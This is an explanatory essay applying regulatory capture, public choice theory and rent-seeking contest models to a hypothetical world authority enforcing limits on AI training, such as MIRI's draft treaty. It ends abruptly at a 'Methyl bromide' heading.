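# Regulatory capture and public choice theory applied to a world enforcement authority

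## What capture means and what a world enforcement authority would be

A world enforcement authority would be a single body, with no rival, that has the power to enforce a limited set of rules on all states and firms. None exists. Regulatory capture happens when those with a private stake in a public body's decisions steer those decisions away from the public purpose the body was founded to serve. Most of what economists and political scientists know about capture comes from national agencies, such as those that license airlines or approve medicines. Many of these scholars study it through public choice theory, which treats voters, officials and lobbyists as people who pursue their own interests, as buyers and sellers do. Whether a world authority would also be captured has become a more practical question now that some AI risk researchers have drafted a treaty for something close to one.

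### Why some people want one

The wish for a world authority is far older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts that its advocates have hoped for an end to war, weapons of mass destruction, pandemics and climate change. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that when two rulers of equal rank fall out, someone with wider jurisdiction has to judge between them. He thought this judge could be trusted because a monarch who possessed the whole earth would have nothing left to want. Public choice theorists start by rejecting that argument. Kant expected a single monarchy over all nations to become a "soulless despotism", and his argument gave rise to the fear of a tyranny that nobody can leave. Capture is a less dramatic failure, in which an authority can go on inspecting, voting and publishing annual reports while its important decisions favour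 a particular party.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and think that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe and that failure could mean human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China alone might gain a couple of years, so they argue that the rule has to bind everyone.

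How persuasive this is depends on how likely the catastrophe seems. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The treaty text that MIRI published in November 2025 establishes two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, which begins with the United States and China and can admit others, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves "challenge inspections" of suspect sites. It also appoints the Technical Body's Director-General, who serves a four-year term and may serve a second. The Council can remove the Director-General at any time. The Technical Body's specialist staff runs the system from day to day, with divisions that track chips, verify how they are used and oversee limits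 on research. Council members fund the system through dues, on a scale that they set themselves.

The draft's central rules limit the computing used to train AI models, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). No one may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must give advance notice, open the code and data to the Technical Body, and get inspectors' approval. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Models from before the treaty may stay in use, but further training on them may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

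To make these caps checkable, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Someone with 16 hidden H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Better algorithms could achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so governments would also ban research that advances towards ASI. The Technical Body can propose changes to the limits and grant exemptions, but any Council member can veto either.

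The draft falls short of a true world enforcement authority in one respect, because Scher and colleagues centralize only what they think must be central and leave the use of force to governments. Each party polices its own territory. Members respond to cheats and outsiders with diplomacy, then sanctions, and then, if they choose, other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development". States therefore decide what happens to those who train a model without permission, but the central organs decide who gets permission, which is often all that someone trying to turn the system to their own advantage would need.

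### The looser body that 22 leaders proposed

Most governments that have taken a public position want something milder. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, carries 22 signatures, from leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries and from the president of the European Commission. The signatories urged companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also invited UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Such a body could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but nothing in the appeal would let it forbid the model. It would have fewer favours to grant than the MIRI bodies, though a firm can still gain a good deal from a standard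 that matches its own product.

Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, but in late October the United States and China had still not signed. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reported that leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting that month, and that experts would then discuss possible international mechanisms. The most concrete idea to come out of the meeting was a small one from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, much as airlines report near misses.

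A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, wanted the proposal to go further and include an independent technical body, modeled on the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Country assessments under that convention pass by consensus minus one, so a single government cannot block a report, even one on itself.

Two larger gatherings took place in November. On the 9th, governments and AI companies announced the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a separate pledge in which developers promised independent testing and early warnings. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how the promises would be enforced. On the 23rd, at a UN summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common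 framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. He hoped for one by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September appeal. But on 1 December EU ministers were calling for someone to launch a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. This suggests that the effort is still at an early stage.

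### Capture, and what it is not

A few terms from economics make the idea of capture more precise, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a city sets up an office to license taxis so that passengers can get home safely, and the office allows only 500 cabs where 2,000 could make a living.

Each of the 500 licence holders earns a *rent*, which is income above what competition would allow. *Rent-seeking* is spending resources to obtain a rent rather than to produce anything. Owners who pay a lobbyist to defend the limit of 500 are rent-seeking, because the spending doesn't help them carry more passengers. The owners have *captured* the office if it keeps the limit because they want it, even though more cabs would serve passengers better. Each owner also has a large stake in the limit, while each passenger has a small one. George Stigler used this difference between concentrated and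 diffuse interests in 1971 to explain why industries so often get the regulation they want.

A *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, who has better information and their own aims. The mayor who appoints the head of the taxi office is a principal, and cannot easily tell whether the head's report on traffic describes the streets accurately or reflects a wish to avoid trouble. The MIRI draft would create a chain of these relationships. Citizens would delegate to governments, governments to the Executive Council, the Council to the Director-General, and the Director-General to staff. Someone seeking a favour could try to influence any link in this chain.

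Capture is different from bribery, although people often use the word as a politer term for it. A bribe is a payment for a decision. An inspector who takes cash to stamp a permit that the applicant deserved anyway is corrupt but has not changed policy. An agency can also come to share its industry's view without anyone breaking a law, through years of attending the same conferences, relying on the industry's data and hoping for later jobs there.

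Honest error is harder to rule out. Scher and colleagues describe their own thresholds as guesses, since nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. If the 10^24 threshold turned out to be ten times too high, that alone would not be evidence of capture. An accuser would have to show who pressed for the number, what they stood to gain, and whether the mistakes kept favouring the same people. Even errors that consistently run in one direction may be innocent, because an agency can decide to err on the side of caution, as MIRI's authors do.

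Any decent regulator needs to hear from the groups its rules affect. Hospitals that ask for permission to train a large diagnostic model may be telling the authority something true and useful about the burden of its rules. The request leads to capture when the authority grants it against its own purpose because of who asked. This test assumes agreement on the purpose. MIRI's proposal has two aims, to stop the advance towards ASI and to preserve access to safe AI, and an official who gives more weight to access than the proposal does is not necessarily captured. Since people can nearly always call a decision they dislike capture, the charge is credible only with evidence of the private interest and how it influenced the decision.

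### Three directions

Capture can weaken rules for everyone. If developers persuaded the Technical Body and the Council to raise the cap on training from 10^24 to 10^25 operations without a safety justification, every developer would gain some freedom and the public would bear the added risk.

Capture can also produce a *carve-out*, which exempts a named party or activity while the general rule stands. A carve-out benefits the winner far more than a weaker rule would, because competitors stay bound. A firm with the only licence to train a model above the cap would hold a monopoly that the authority enforced.

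The least obvious direction for capture is towards stricter rules for rivals. By mid-2025, on MIRI's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and the draft would let people keep running them. The owner of a good one might well lobby for a lower cap on new training and argue for it on safety grounds, perhaps sincerely. An outside critic who looked only for lax enforcement would miss this. The lower cap might even make the world safer from ASI, while giving the incumbent a rent and everyone else worse and more expensive services.

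### How it would differ from a national regulator

Five features set a world enforcement authority apart from the agencies that most research on capture describes.

- It has no rival. When one country's medicines agency delays a drug that its neighbours have approved, patients can see the difference and complain. Nobody could compare a world authority with the one next door.
- The parties that it regulates most closely are few, and their stakes are very large. Only a small number of firms and states can train models near the cap, and a ruling could decide whether a firm has a business or a state keeps a military advantage.
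- Much of its work is secret. Its staff would see training code and data that may include trade secrets and classified material, so outsiders could rarely check whether an approval was deserved.
- It has coercive power behind it, up to sanctions and beyond. The more a body can do to an offender, the more its friendship is worth, and the more damage it can do to a friend's competitor.
- No higher court stands over it. A firm that loses before a national regulator can usually appeal to judges, and a parliament can rewrite the statute. A court able to overrule a world authority would exist only if the founding states created one and then obeyed it. The MIRI draft does commit its parties to a process for resolving disputes, with the aim of avoiding unnecessary "Protective Actions" such as disabling a violator's chips.

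Some of these features can make capture harder. Threatening to move abroad is one of a company's more effective ways to resist a national rule, but the threat is useless against a body with worldwide reach. Having few regulated parties may also help if they are enemies, since each has a reason to expose favours to the others. Secrecy looks like the worst of the five features because it weakens every check on capture.

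### What evidence by analogy can show

No world enforcement authority has ever existed, so all the evidence on how one might be captured comes from institutions that resemble it in some respects.

In a formal model, an economist assumes certain players, prizes and rules, then derives how much each player will spend to win. If the derivation is sound, the result holds wherever the assumptions hold, including in a world that does not exist yet. But the derivation cannot establish whether a chip manufacturer or a foreign ministry behaves like the player in the equations. Laboratory experiments help a little with that. Experimenters give volunteers real money, let them compete for a prize, and change one rule at a time, so they can trace a change in behaviour to its cause. But the volunteers are often students and the sums are small, so the results may not apply to governments competing over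 a technology that they think could kill them.

Statistical studies examine real officials making decisions with real stakes. Researchers compare hundreds of decisions to test, for instance, whether governments that vote with a powerful donor receive more aid. These studies can show that a pattern exists and measure its size. Causes are harder to establish, because the donor may simply like governments that already agree with it. The studies also cover only what somebody recorded, so they miss favours that left no trace.

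Case histories, especially those based on court files and official inquiries, show how capture is carried out, including who paid, who telephoned, and who drafted the text that the committee adopted. They provide little evidence of how often capture happens, because investigators tend to look into scandals and hardly anyone writes the history of a committee that nobody tried to corrupt.

Existing world bodies are also an imperfect guide. Most have little power to coerce, so a favour from them is worth less than one from a world enforcement authority would be, and their record may understate the pressure on such an authority. But the record may overstate how easily the authority would be captured, because two great powers that feared extinction might watch their joint inspectors much more closely than anyone has watched a sports federation or a committee on food standards. We cannot tell from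 the records alone which error is larger.

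## Models of why small groups with large stakes prevail

A favour to one industry usually hurts far more people than it helps, and in a democracy those people could vote it down, but they often don't. Mancur Olson, an American economist, worked out the basic reason in the 1960s, and George Stigler, Sam Peltzman and Gary Becker, all of the University of Chicago, built theories of regulation on the same idea. They wrote about national politics, and some of their assumptions about elections and prices would not hold for a world authority.

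### Olson on who pays for a common cause

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that, contrary to common belief, people who share an interest may do nothing to further it, even when they are all rational, would all gain and agree on what to do. His argument concerns a *collective good*, a benefit that reaches every member of a group once anyone has paid for it. If one landowner hires a lobbyist who gets property taxes cut, the neighbours' taxes fall too.

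Say that a campaign costs C and that success would be worth V to the whole group. A member who receives a fraction F of the group's gain will pay for the campaign alone only if

F × V > C

The rest of the gain goes to other people, so a self-interested member ignores it. In a large group F is tiny for nearly everyone, and each member does better by *free-riding*, or letting others pay and enjoying the result anyway. Olson found an early version of this idea in David Hume, who wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the expense to the rest.

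A group will probably get at least some of what it wants if one member's share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost of providing it. In somewhat larger groups, no member would pay the whole cost alone, but everybody would notice if one member stopped contributing. Olson thought nobody could predict from theory whether such a group would reach an agreement. Very large groups need compulsion, or a separate reward for those who contribute, which is why he considered compulsory membership indispensable to most labour unions.

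The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that Olson's claim about large groups soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, the claim is too strong. People give money to causes that bring them no measurable return, and MIRI is itself a nonprofit that works for a benefit spread over everyone alive. Olson admitted that altruists might behave differently, but he thought this rarely mattered in practice.

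### Four firms against eight billion people

A world authority might consider an exemption worth $3 billion to each of four firms, or $12 billion in all. If the exemption cost each of the world's 8 billion people $2, or $16 billion in all, perhaps through higher prices, the world would be $4 billion poorer.

If a successful lobbying campaign costs $1 billion, any one of the firms could pay for all of it and still gain $2 billion. A counter-campaign at the same price would save the public $16 billion, but a person who paid for it would get back only $2. Even reading the proposal could take more than $2 worth of a person's time. The economist Anthony Downs used the term rational ignorance for choosing not to learn about an issue for this reason.

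The firms have a milder version of the same problem. Each counts only its own quarter of the gain, so it stops adding to the campaign when another dollar would bring the four firms less than $4 in total. They therefore lobby less than their joint interest would justify. If the campaign cost $4 billion, no firm would fund it alone, and they would have to bargain. If one firm stood to make $9 billion and the others $1 billion each, the big firm would probably pay and the others would free-ride. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he thought it could help explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of the United Nations and NATO.

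Firms that want a looser rule for everyone will welcome another firm to share the cost of lobbying, but firms that want an exemption for their own group in a market of fixed size would rather keep it out, since its sales would come from theirs. An exemption for a single named firm removes the free-riding, but it also makes the firms compete for it, and how much they would then spend is a separate question.

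### Stigler's market for regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as something that industries buy and politicians sell. Politicians control the power to coerce, which no company has. An industry pays them with votes and with resources such as campaign money and fund-raising help. He listed four favours that it might want in return:

- *Money.* American airlines had received $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies by 1968, in some cases without carrying mail.
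- *Control over the entry of rivals.* The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.
- *Power over substitutes and complements.* Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
- *Fixed prices.* A ban on paying interest on demand deposits spared banks from competing for them.

Stigler expected any industry with enough influence to seek control over entry. He thought it would usually prefer this to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share. A world authority would have little cash to hand out, but its permits to train AI models would control entry. A ban on research into more efficient algorithms could also restrict substitutes, which would benefit a firm whose main advantage is a large licensed cluster of chips.

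Politicians agree to trade favours for industry support because refusing could lose them their seats. If a legislator turns down ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone more accommodating. The people harmed by each favour have only a small grievance. Stigler doubted that anyone could stay in office on the combined support of those who opposed oil import quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy yards. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operated mainly for its benefit.

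Stigler's best evidence came from weight limits on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, stood to gain from strict ones. Stigler compared states and found that they allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. All three relationships were statistically significant. The limits in Texas and Louisiana plainly showed the railways' influence. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

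The road-quality result is harder to interpret as capture, since a legislature that cared only about the public would also keep heavy trucks off weak roads. Stigler included road quality to represent the public's interest, and he conceded that causation could be reversed, with states building good roads where trucks were most useful.

Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large or if its members were concentrated in big cities, where they could organize more easily. More than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he called the results disappointing. When he pooled the occupations, earlier licensing was clearly associated with city living but hardly at all with size. Veterinarians fit his theory better. Their customers were livestock farmers, an identifiable group with a reason to resist,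 and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later.

In an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, collected by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Peltzman describes working in 1971 on a White House plan to let trucks and railways compete more freely. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against it. Gerald Ford, then a party leader in Congress, told the planners that most of the 435 House members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan failed. The railways and large shippers, which stood to gain, also had a lot of money at stake but had not lobbied for the plan. Peltzman thinks that organized groups often prefer a system they have learned to work with. As president, Ford revived the plan when inflation and railway bankruptcies had made the old system expensive, and within five years Congress had passed all of it. A large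 stake evidently helps a group, but it doesn't guarantee that the group will lobby or win.

### Why the winners don't get everything

In 1976 Peltzman, who had been Stigler's student, published a model in which an official needs support from both producers and consumers. Higher profits win the official support from the industry, and higher prices lose support among consumers. The official therefore raises the price until

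support gained from the extra profit = support lost from the extra price

A self-interested official will keep the price below the monopoly level, because near that level a small increase adds almost nothing to profit but still annoys consumers. The official won't stay near the competitive price either, because a small increase there may please producers more than it angers consumers. The resulting price gives both sides something but favors the better organized one.

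A limit on AI training can take the place of the regulated price in Peltzman's model. Loosening the limit would raise developers' profits and everyone else's risk. An official who needed support from both developers and the public would set it somewhere between what developers want and what a cautious public would choose. The official would tighten the limit after a frightening accident and loosen it in years without one.

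In Becker's 1983 model, two groups put pressure on the government, one that receives a subsidy and one that pays for it. The outcome depends on how efficiently each group turns money and effort into influence. Becker also took into account the waste that a transfer causes. In the example above, the public loses $16 billion so that the firms can gain $12 billion. If greater waste raised the public's loss to $32 billion, the firms would push no harder for the same $12 billion, but the public would have twice as much reason to resist. Greater waste generally makes theләosers push harder and the winners push less. Becker used this to explain why governments sometimes correct market failures as well as handing out favours, since an efficient policy meets less resistance.

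Competition between pressure groups can screen out the most wasteful favours only if somebody is already pressing on the public's behalf. Doubling the cost of the exemption raises each person's loss from $2 to $4, which is still too little for any of them to organize a campaign.

### Wilson's four cases and Yandle's coalition

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that one theory could cover all regulation. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* recounts that in the late 1970s he sent students to study government agencies and test capture theory against what they found. He sorted policies by whether few or many people would benefit and whether few or many would bear the costs. The examples below come from a Stanford page, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

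| | A few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Client politics (river and harbour works) |
| **Many benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare payments) |

Stigler's theory fits client politics best. When both sides are small and have large stakes, they fight each other and neither can count on winning. In entrepreneurial politics, a law that benefits many people has to overcome a few determined opponents, so it usually needs a champion who can stir up public feeling, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Wilson's cases do not show how common each kind is. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of the resulting book, DeLong noted that Wilson admitted he had not chosen the agencies systematically.

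The economist Bruce Yandle described how public-spirited campaigners and profit-seekers can support the same law. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, since the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans and the bootleggers had money to help keep them in place.

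Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. Lancieri and Zingales, introducing the essays on Stigler, mention that Hewlett-Packard pushed for tighter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. A rule can raise rivals' costs even if nobody designed it as a favour. Conversable Economist, summarizing a later article by Peltzman, points to the cost of proving that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can bear more easily than small ones.

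A rule that bootleggers support can still be a good one, and the Baptists may have been right to oppose Sunday liquor sales. But the allies are likely to disagree over the details, because the Baptists wanted people to stop drinking while the bootleggers wanted them to keep drinking and buy from them instead. Likewise, people who fear AI catastrophe and the owners of existing AI models are allies on a low training cap, but they might disagree about restricting existing models too.

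### What the models predict for a rule against catastrophe

A rule that prevents a dangerous training run gives everyone on earth a slightly better chance of staying alive, while most of the cost falls on a few developers and the states that host them. In Wilson's terms this is entrepreneurial politics, and clean air is the closest domestic parallel. Melnick describes people who want to breathe clean air as a classic large, disorganized group, opposed by a fairly small number of companies that would have to pay. The United States expanded environmental and safety regulation enormously in the 1970s over the objections of industry, although a simple reading of Olson implies that strong environmental laws should hardly exist. Peltzman counts this expansion against Stigler's original theory.

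But Peltzman thinks Stigler was closer to right about what happens after an agency opens. Industries often resist a new regulator and then play a prominent part in what it does. For a world authority, this suggests that a frightening event might get a strict treaty passed over developers' objections, and that the danger of capture would come later, when the authority issues permits. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, stresses that Wilson classified *changes* in policy. The treaty itself would benefit the many at the expense of a few. Each later exemption would be client politics, because it would benefit a few at the expense of the many, and the public whose alarm had produced the treaty would probably no longer be paying attention.

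Olson's argument also implies that governments would underfund the authority. Every state would be protected whether or not it paid, so the largest members would pay most of the bill and still fund less inspection than would be best for the members as a group.

### Where a world authority breaks the assumptions

These theories rely heavily on elections. In the economic theory of regulation, as summarized in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (Peltzman, 1989), interest groups influence politicians or regulators by giving them financial or other support. The members of MIRI's Executive Council and its Director-General would not be elected, so a firm would have to seek influence in other ways, such as lobbying the governments on the Council.

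Without elections, the public could lose its influence over officials. In Peltzman's model, consumers restrain an official only because the official values their support. An official who doesn't value it has no reason to keep the industry's profits below their maximum. Stigler argued that a party with no effective rival would invite requests for favours and demand more in return. Olson observed that when everyone must agree, a single holdout can demand most of the gain. The Council members' veto in the MIRI draft might therefore make exemptions rarer and each member's consent more valuable.

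The assumption of many small voters also fails, which partly helps the public. Governments can tax, which is the sort of compulsion Olson thought a large group needed. China and India each have about 1.4 billion people, so at $2 a head the imagined exemption would cost each country about $2.8 billion, nearly as much as any one firm would gain. Either government could afford a $1 billion campaign against it. The United States would lose only about $700 million, and if all four firms were American, a government that counted their profits as a national gain would support the exemption. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether governments act for their citizens or for their companies, which can't be determined from Olson's arithmetic.

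A slightly higher chance of human extinction also has no market price, whereas travellers can see what an air ticket costs. Suppose, arbitrarily, that each person values their life at $1 million. The exemption would then do $12 billion of harm, enough to cancel everything the firms gain, if it raised the chance of killing everyone by about 1.5 in a million. Nobody can measure a risk that small. If the added risk were one in a thousand, the loss would be $1,000 per person and $8 trillion in total. In Becker's model, so much waste should provoke fierce resistance, but only from people who believed the estimate, and the firms would have strong reason to dispute it.

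## Models and laboratory experiments on contests for exemptions

When an authority will grant an exemption to only one of several firms, no firm can leave the lobbying to the others. Each has to decide how much to spend against its rivals, a situation economists call a contest. The spending may decide who wins, but it also uses up money and talent that could have produced something, even if the most deserving firm gets the exemption.

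### Why the fight itself is a cost

In the 1950s economists began to measure the harm that monopolies do, and their estimates were tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two estimates for the United States, of 0.01% and 0.07% of national product. They included only the loss from purchases that customers gave up because the price was too high. They left out the extra money that customers paid to the monopolist, because the monopolist gained what the customers lost.

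Gordon Tullock, an American economist, objected in 1967 that firms will spend money to receive such a transfer. Suppose a firm invests $99 to drive out its competitors and then earns a monopoly profit of $100. Its accounts will show a profit of $1, and an economist who looks at them will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters, although the firm spent $99 to obtain it. Tullock compared this to theft. A stolen television still works, but society loses the burglar's time and the householder's spending on locks. Three journals rejected the article, two on the grounds that it was wrong. George Stigler rejected it for the third, saying that its ideas were already well known.

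The activity got its name seven years later from the economist Anne Krueger, who had not cited Tullock's article and had probably never seen it. Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), studied licences to import goods into countries that restricted imports. She described three ways of handing them out, each with its own kind of waste:

- If officials allocate licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms build factories that they don't need.
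- If officials divide them equally among applicants, too many small importers enter the business and each runs below its efficient size.
- If officials use their own judgement, firms travel to the capital, hire officials' relatives and pay bribes.

Krueger argued that bribes draw resources into a contest as well as transferring money. People who hope for a job that attracts bribes will pay for extra education and stay unemployed while they wait for a post.

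She estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents, which equals the cost of competing for them only if the competitors together spend as much as the rents are worth. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, made that assumption for a wider set of controls and estimated the cost at 30 to 45% of India's national product. A loss that large is hard to believe, so the assumption needs checking.

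### Tullock's contest

In 1980 Tullock published a model that predicts how much the competitors will spend. Firm *i* spends x_i, and its chance of winning is

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

The number r measures how strongly spending influences the decision. With r = 0, spending makes no difference. With r = 1, the contest works like a lottery in which every dollar buys one ticket, and with a very large r, the biggest spender always wins. Losers don't get their money back, whatever the value of r.

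Each firm picks the spending that maximizes its chance of winning times the value of the prize, V, minus what it spends. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, derive the result for n identical firms. When none of them can gain by changing its spending alone, each spends

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Suppose five firms want one exemption worth $10 billion, and r = 1. Each spends 1 × 4 × $10 billion / 25, or $1.6 billion. Together they spend $8 billion trying to win, which is 80% of the prize. This share is the *rent dissipation*. Each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $2 billion, so its expected profit is $400 million.

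All five firms would be better off if each spent $1 million, since their chances would stay the same. But then any one firm could spend $50 million instead and almost certainly win. At $1.6 billion each, no firm gains by spending more, because another $10 million would improve its chance by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $10 million.

With two firms, dissipation falls to 50%, and with ten it rises to 90%. If spending matters less, so that r = 0.5, the five firms spend $4 billion instead of $8 billion. The formula stops working when r exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 1.25 for five firms, because firms following it would then expect to lose money. If the top spender always wins, equal rivals together spend the full value of the prize on average, even if there are only two of them, so the early estimates would have been right in that case. AI may make lobbying cheaper, but that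 wouldn't reduce total spending in this model, because firms that could buy influence at half the price would buy twice as much.

### When one side wants it more

Rivals rarely have equal stakes. If the exemption is worth V₁ to one firm and V₂ to another, and r = 1, the first firm spends

x₁ = V₁² × V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)²

and the second spends the same with V₁ and V₂ exchanged. With stakes of $10 billion and $2 billion, the first firm spends about $1.39 billion and the second about $0.28 billion. The firm with the larger stake wins 10 times out of 12, or 83% of the time.

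Their total of $1.67 billion is a third of what two firms with $10 billion stakes would have spent. The weaker firm expects to lose and spends little, so the stronger firm can win cheaply.

Hillman and Ursprung show that the same formulas apply to two groups if each member pays voluntarily and all members of the winning group benefit. The formulas then use the stake of a single member, and the size of the group has no effect. This gives a strange result for the earlier example, in which four firms each stand to gain $3 billion from an exemption that costs 8 billion people $2 each. Total spending on both sides would be just under $2, and the public would win about once in 1.5 billion contests.

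The example is simplified, since a real campaign has fixed costs and governments can act for their citizens. But it separates two easily confused ideas, dissipation (how much the contestants waste) and capture (who gets their way). Contestants may waste almost nothing because nobody is resisting.

### What volunteers do with real money

Economists have tested Tullock's contest in laboratories since 1989, when Millner and Pratt put volunteers in pairs to compete for $8. The pairs changed each round, and each person's chance of winning depended on how much both members of the pair chose to spend. The theory predicts that each person will spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more.

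Most later experiments found the same. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies with equal contestants, and 28 reported statistically significant overspending. The median was 72% above the prediction, and those 28 ranged from 10% to 256% above it. In some experiments, the average participant lost money.

Overspending grows with the number of rivals. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues that compared groups of two, four and nine. The last column below combines the theory's prediction with the overspending they found.

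| Rivals | Predicted total spending, share of prize | Overspending above prediction | Implied total spending, share of prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

Nine people fighting over a prize used up nearly three times what it was worth.

People overspend partly because they make mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120 tokens, and the predicted spending was 22.5 tokens each. Participants who could spend up to 60 tokens spent 29.3 on average, while those who could spend only 40 spent 21.0. Confused participants who pick a number at random will, on average, pick a higher one when the limit is higher. The two studies that found no significant overspending also had low limits. Mistakes also lose contestants little money, since someone in a group of four who spends twice the predicted amount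 still earns almost half of the predicted profit.

People also seem to enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of a similar contest, Sheremeta offered participants a final prize of zero and told them they would still have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40% bid something. Some may have felt that the experimenter expected a bid, but those who bid more for the zero prize had also tended to bid more for the real prizes.

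It is unclear how much of this would hold outside the laboratory. A company deciding whether to spend $1.6 billion would consult lawyers and former officials and have to justify the cost to its owners. That should catch some of the errors that a student makes with a few dollars. Participants also tend to play with the experimenter's money, and Sheremeta reports that they spend less when they have had to earn it first. Other differences might raise real spending. A chief executive may care more about beating a well-known competitor than a student cares about beating a stranger, and a government that fears a military disadvantage may disregard the cost entirely. Experiments with an $8 prize can't measure either motive. They do establish that adding rivals raises spending even when the players aren't calculating perfectly.

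### Why real lobbying looks so cheap

Outside the laboratory, the puzzle is instead why people spend so little on rent-seeking. Hillman and Ursprung recount that by 1972 Tullock had concluded that rent-seeking in the United States was an order of magnitude smaller than the benefits at stake would suggest. Economists call this the Tullock paradox.

Tullock preferred the explanation that voters punish politicians for obvious favours, so the favours have to be small or well hidden. A city that wants to please its bus drivers can increase the demand for drivers by running more buses on routes that hardly anyone uses, because people would notice if it simply raised their pay. The drivers gain less than they would from a pay rise of the same cost, so they have less reason to lobby. The total waste may be no smaller, since the city now pays for nearly empty buses.

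He also pointed to free-riding within the groups that do most of the lobbying in democracies.

*Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) offers a third explanation, which covers both the overspending in laboratories and the underspending outside. It assumes that each extra dollar of prize means less to the contestant than the one before, while the cost of effort doesn't shrink in the same way. Contestants then spend a lot relative to small prizes and little relative to large ones. In one version of the model, where satisfaction grows with the square root of the winnings, a prize 100 times as large attracts only 10 times as much spending. The assumption is plausible for a person but less convincing for a company, whose shareholders have no obvious reason to value the second billion less than the first.

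The paradox may also come partly from poor measurement. Krueger's unneeded factories would not appear in a register of lobbyists. Hillman and Ursprung note that governments have little incentive to collect data on the favours they hand out, so researchers have instead counted things such as lawyers in a population, or expensive restaurants and golf courses in capital cities. These counts can't establish how much a dollar of lobbying earns.

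Even a reliable figure for returns would be easy to misread. In the unequal contest above, the stronger firm spends $1.39 billion and wins $8.3 billion on average, a sixfold return, but spending another dollar would raise its average winnings by only one dollar. A very high average return may therefore mean that a firm's opponents are weak, and doesn't prove that firms lobby too little.

The paradox would probably be milder at a world authority, because it would have few petitioners and its officials would be unelected. For similar reasons, Hillman and Ursprung expect the most rent-seeking in autocracies, where rulers can openly reward individuals.

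### Methyl bromide

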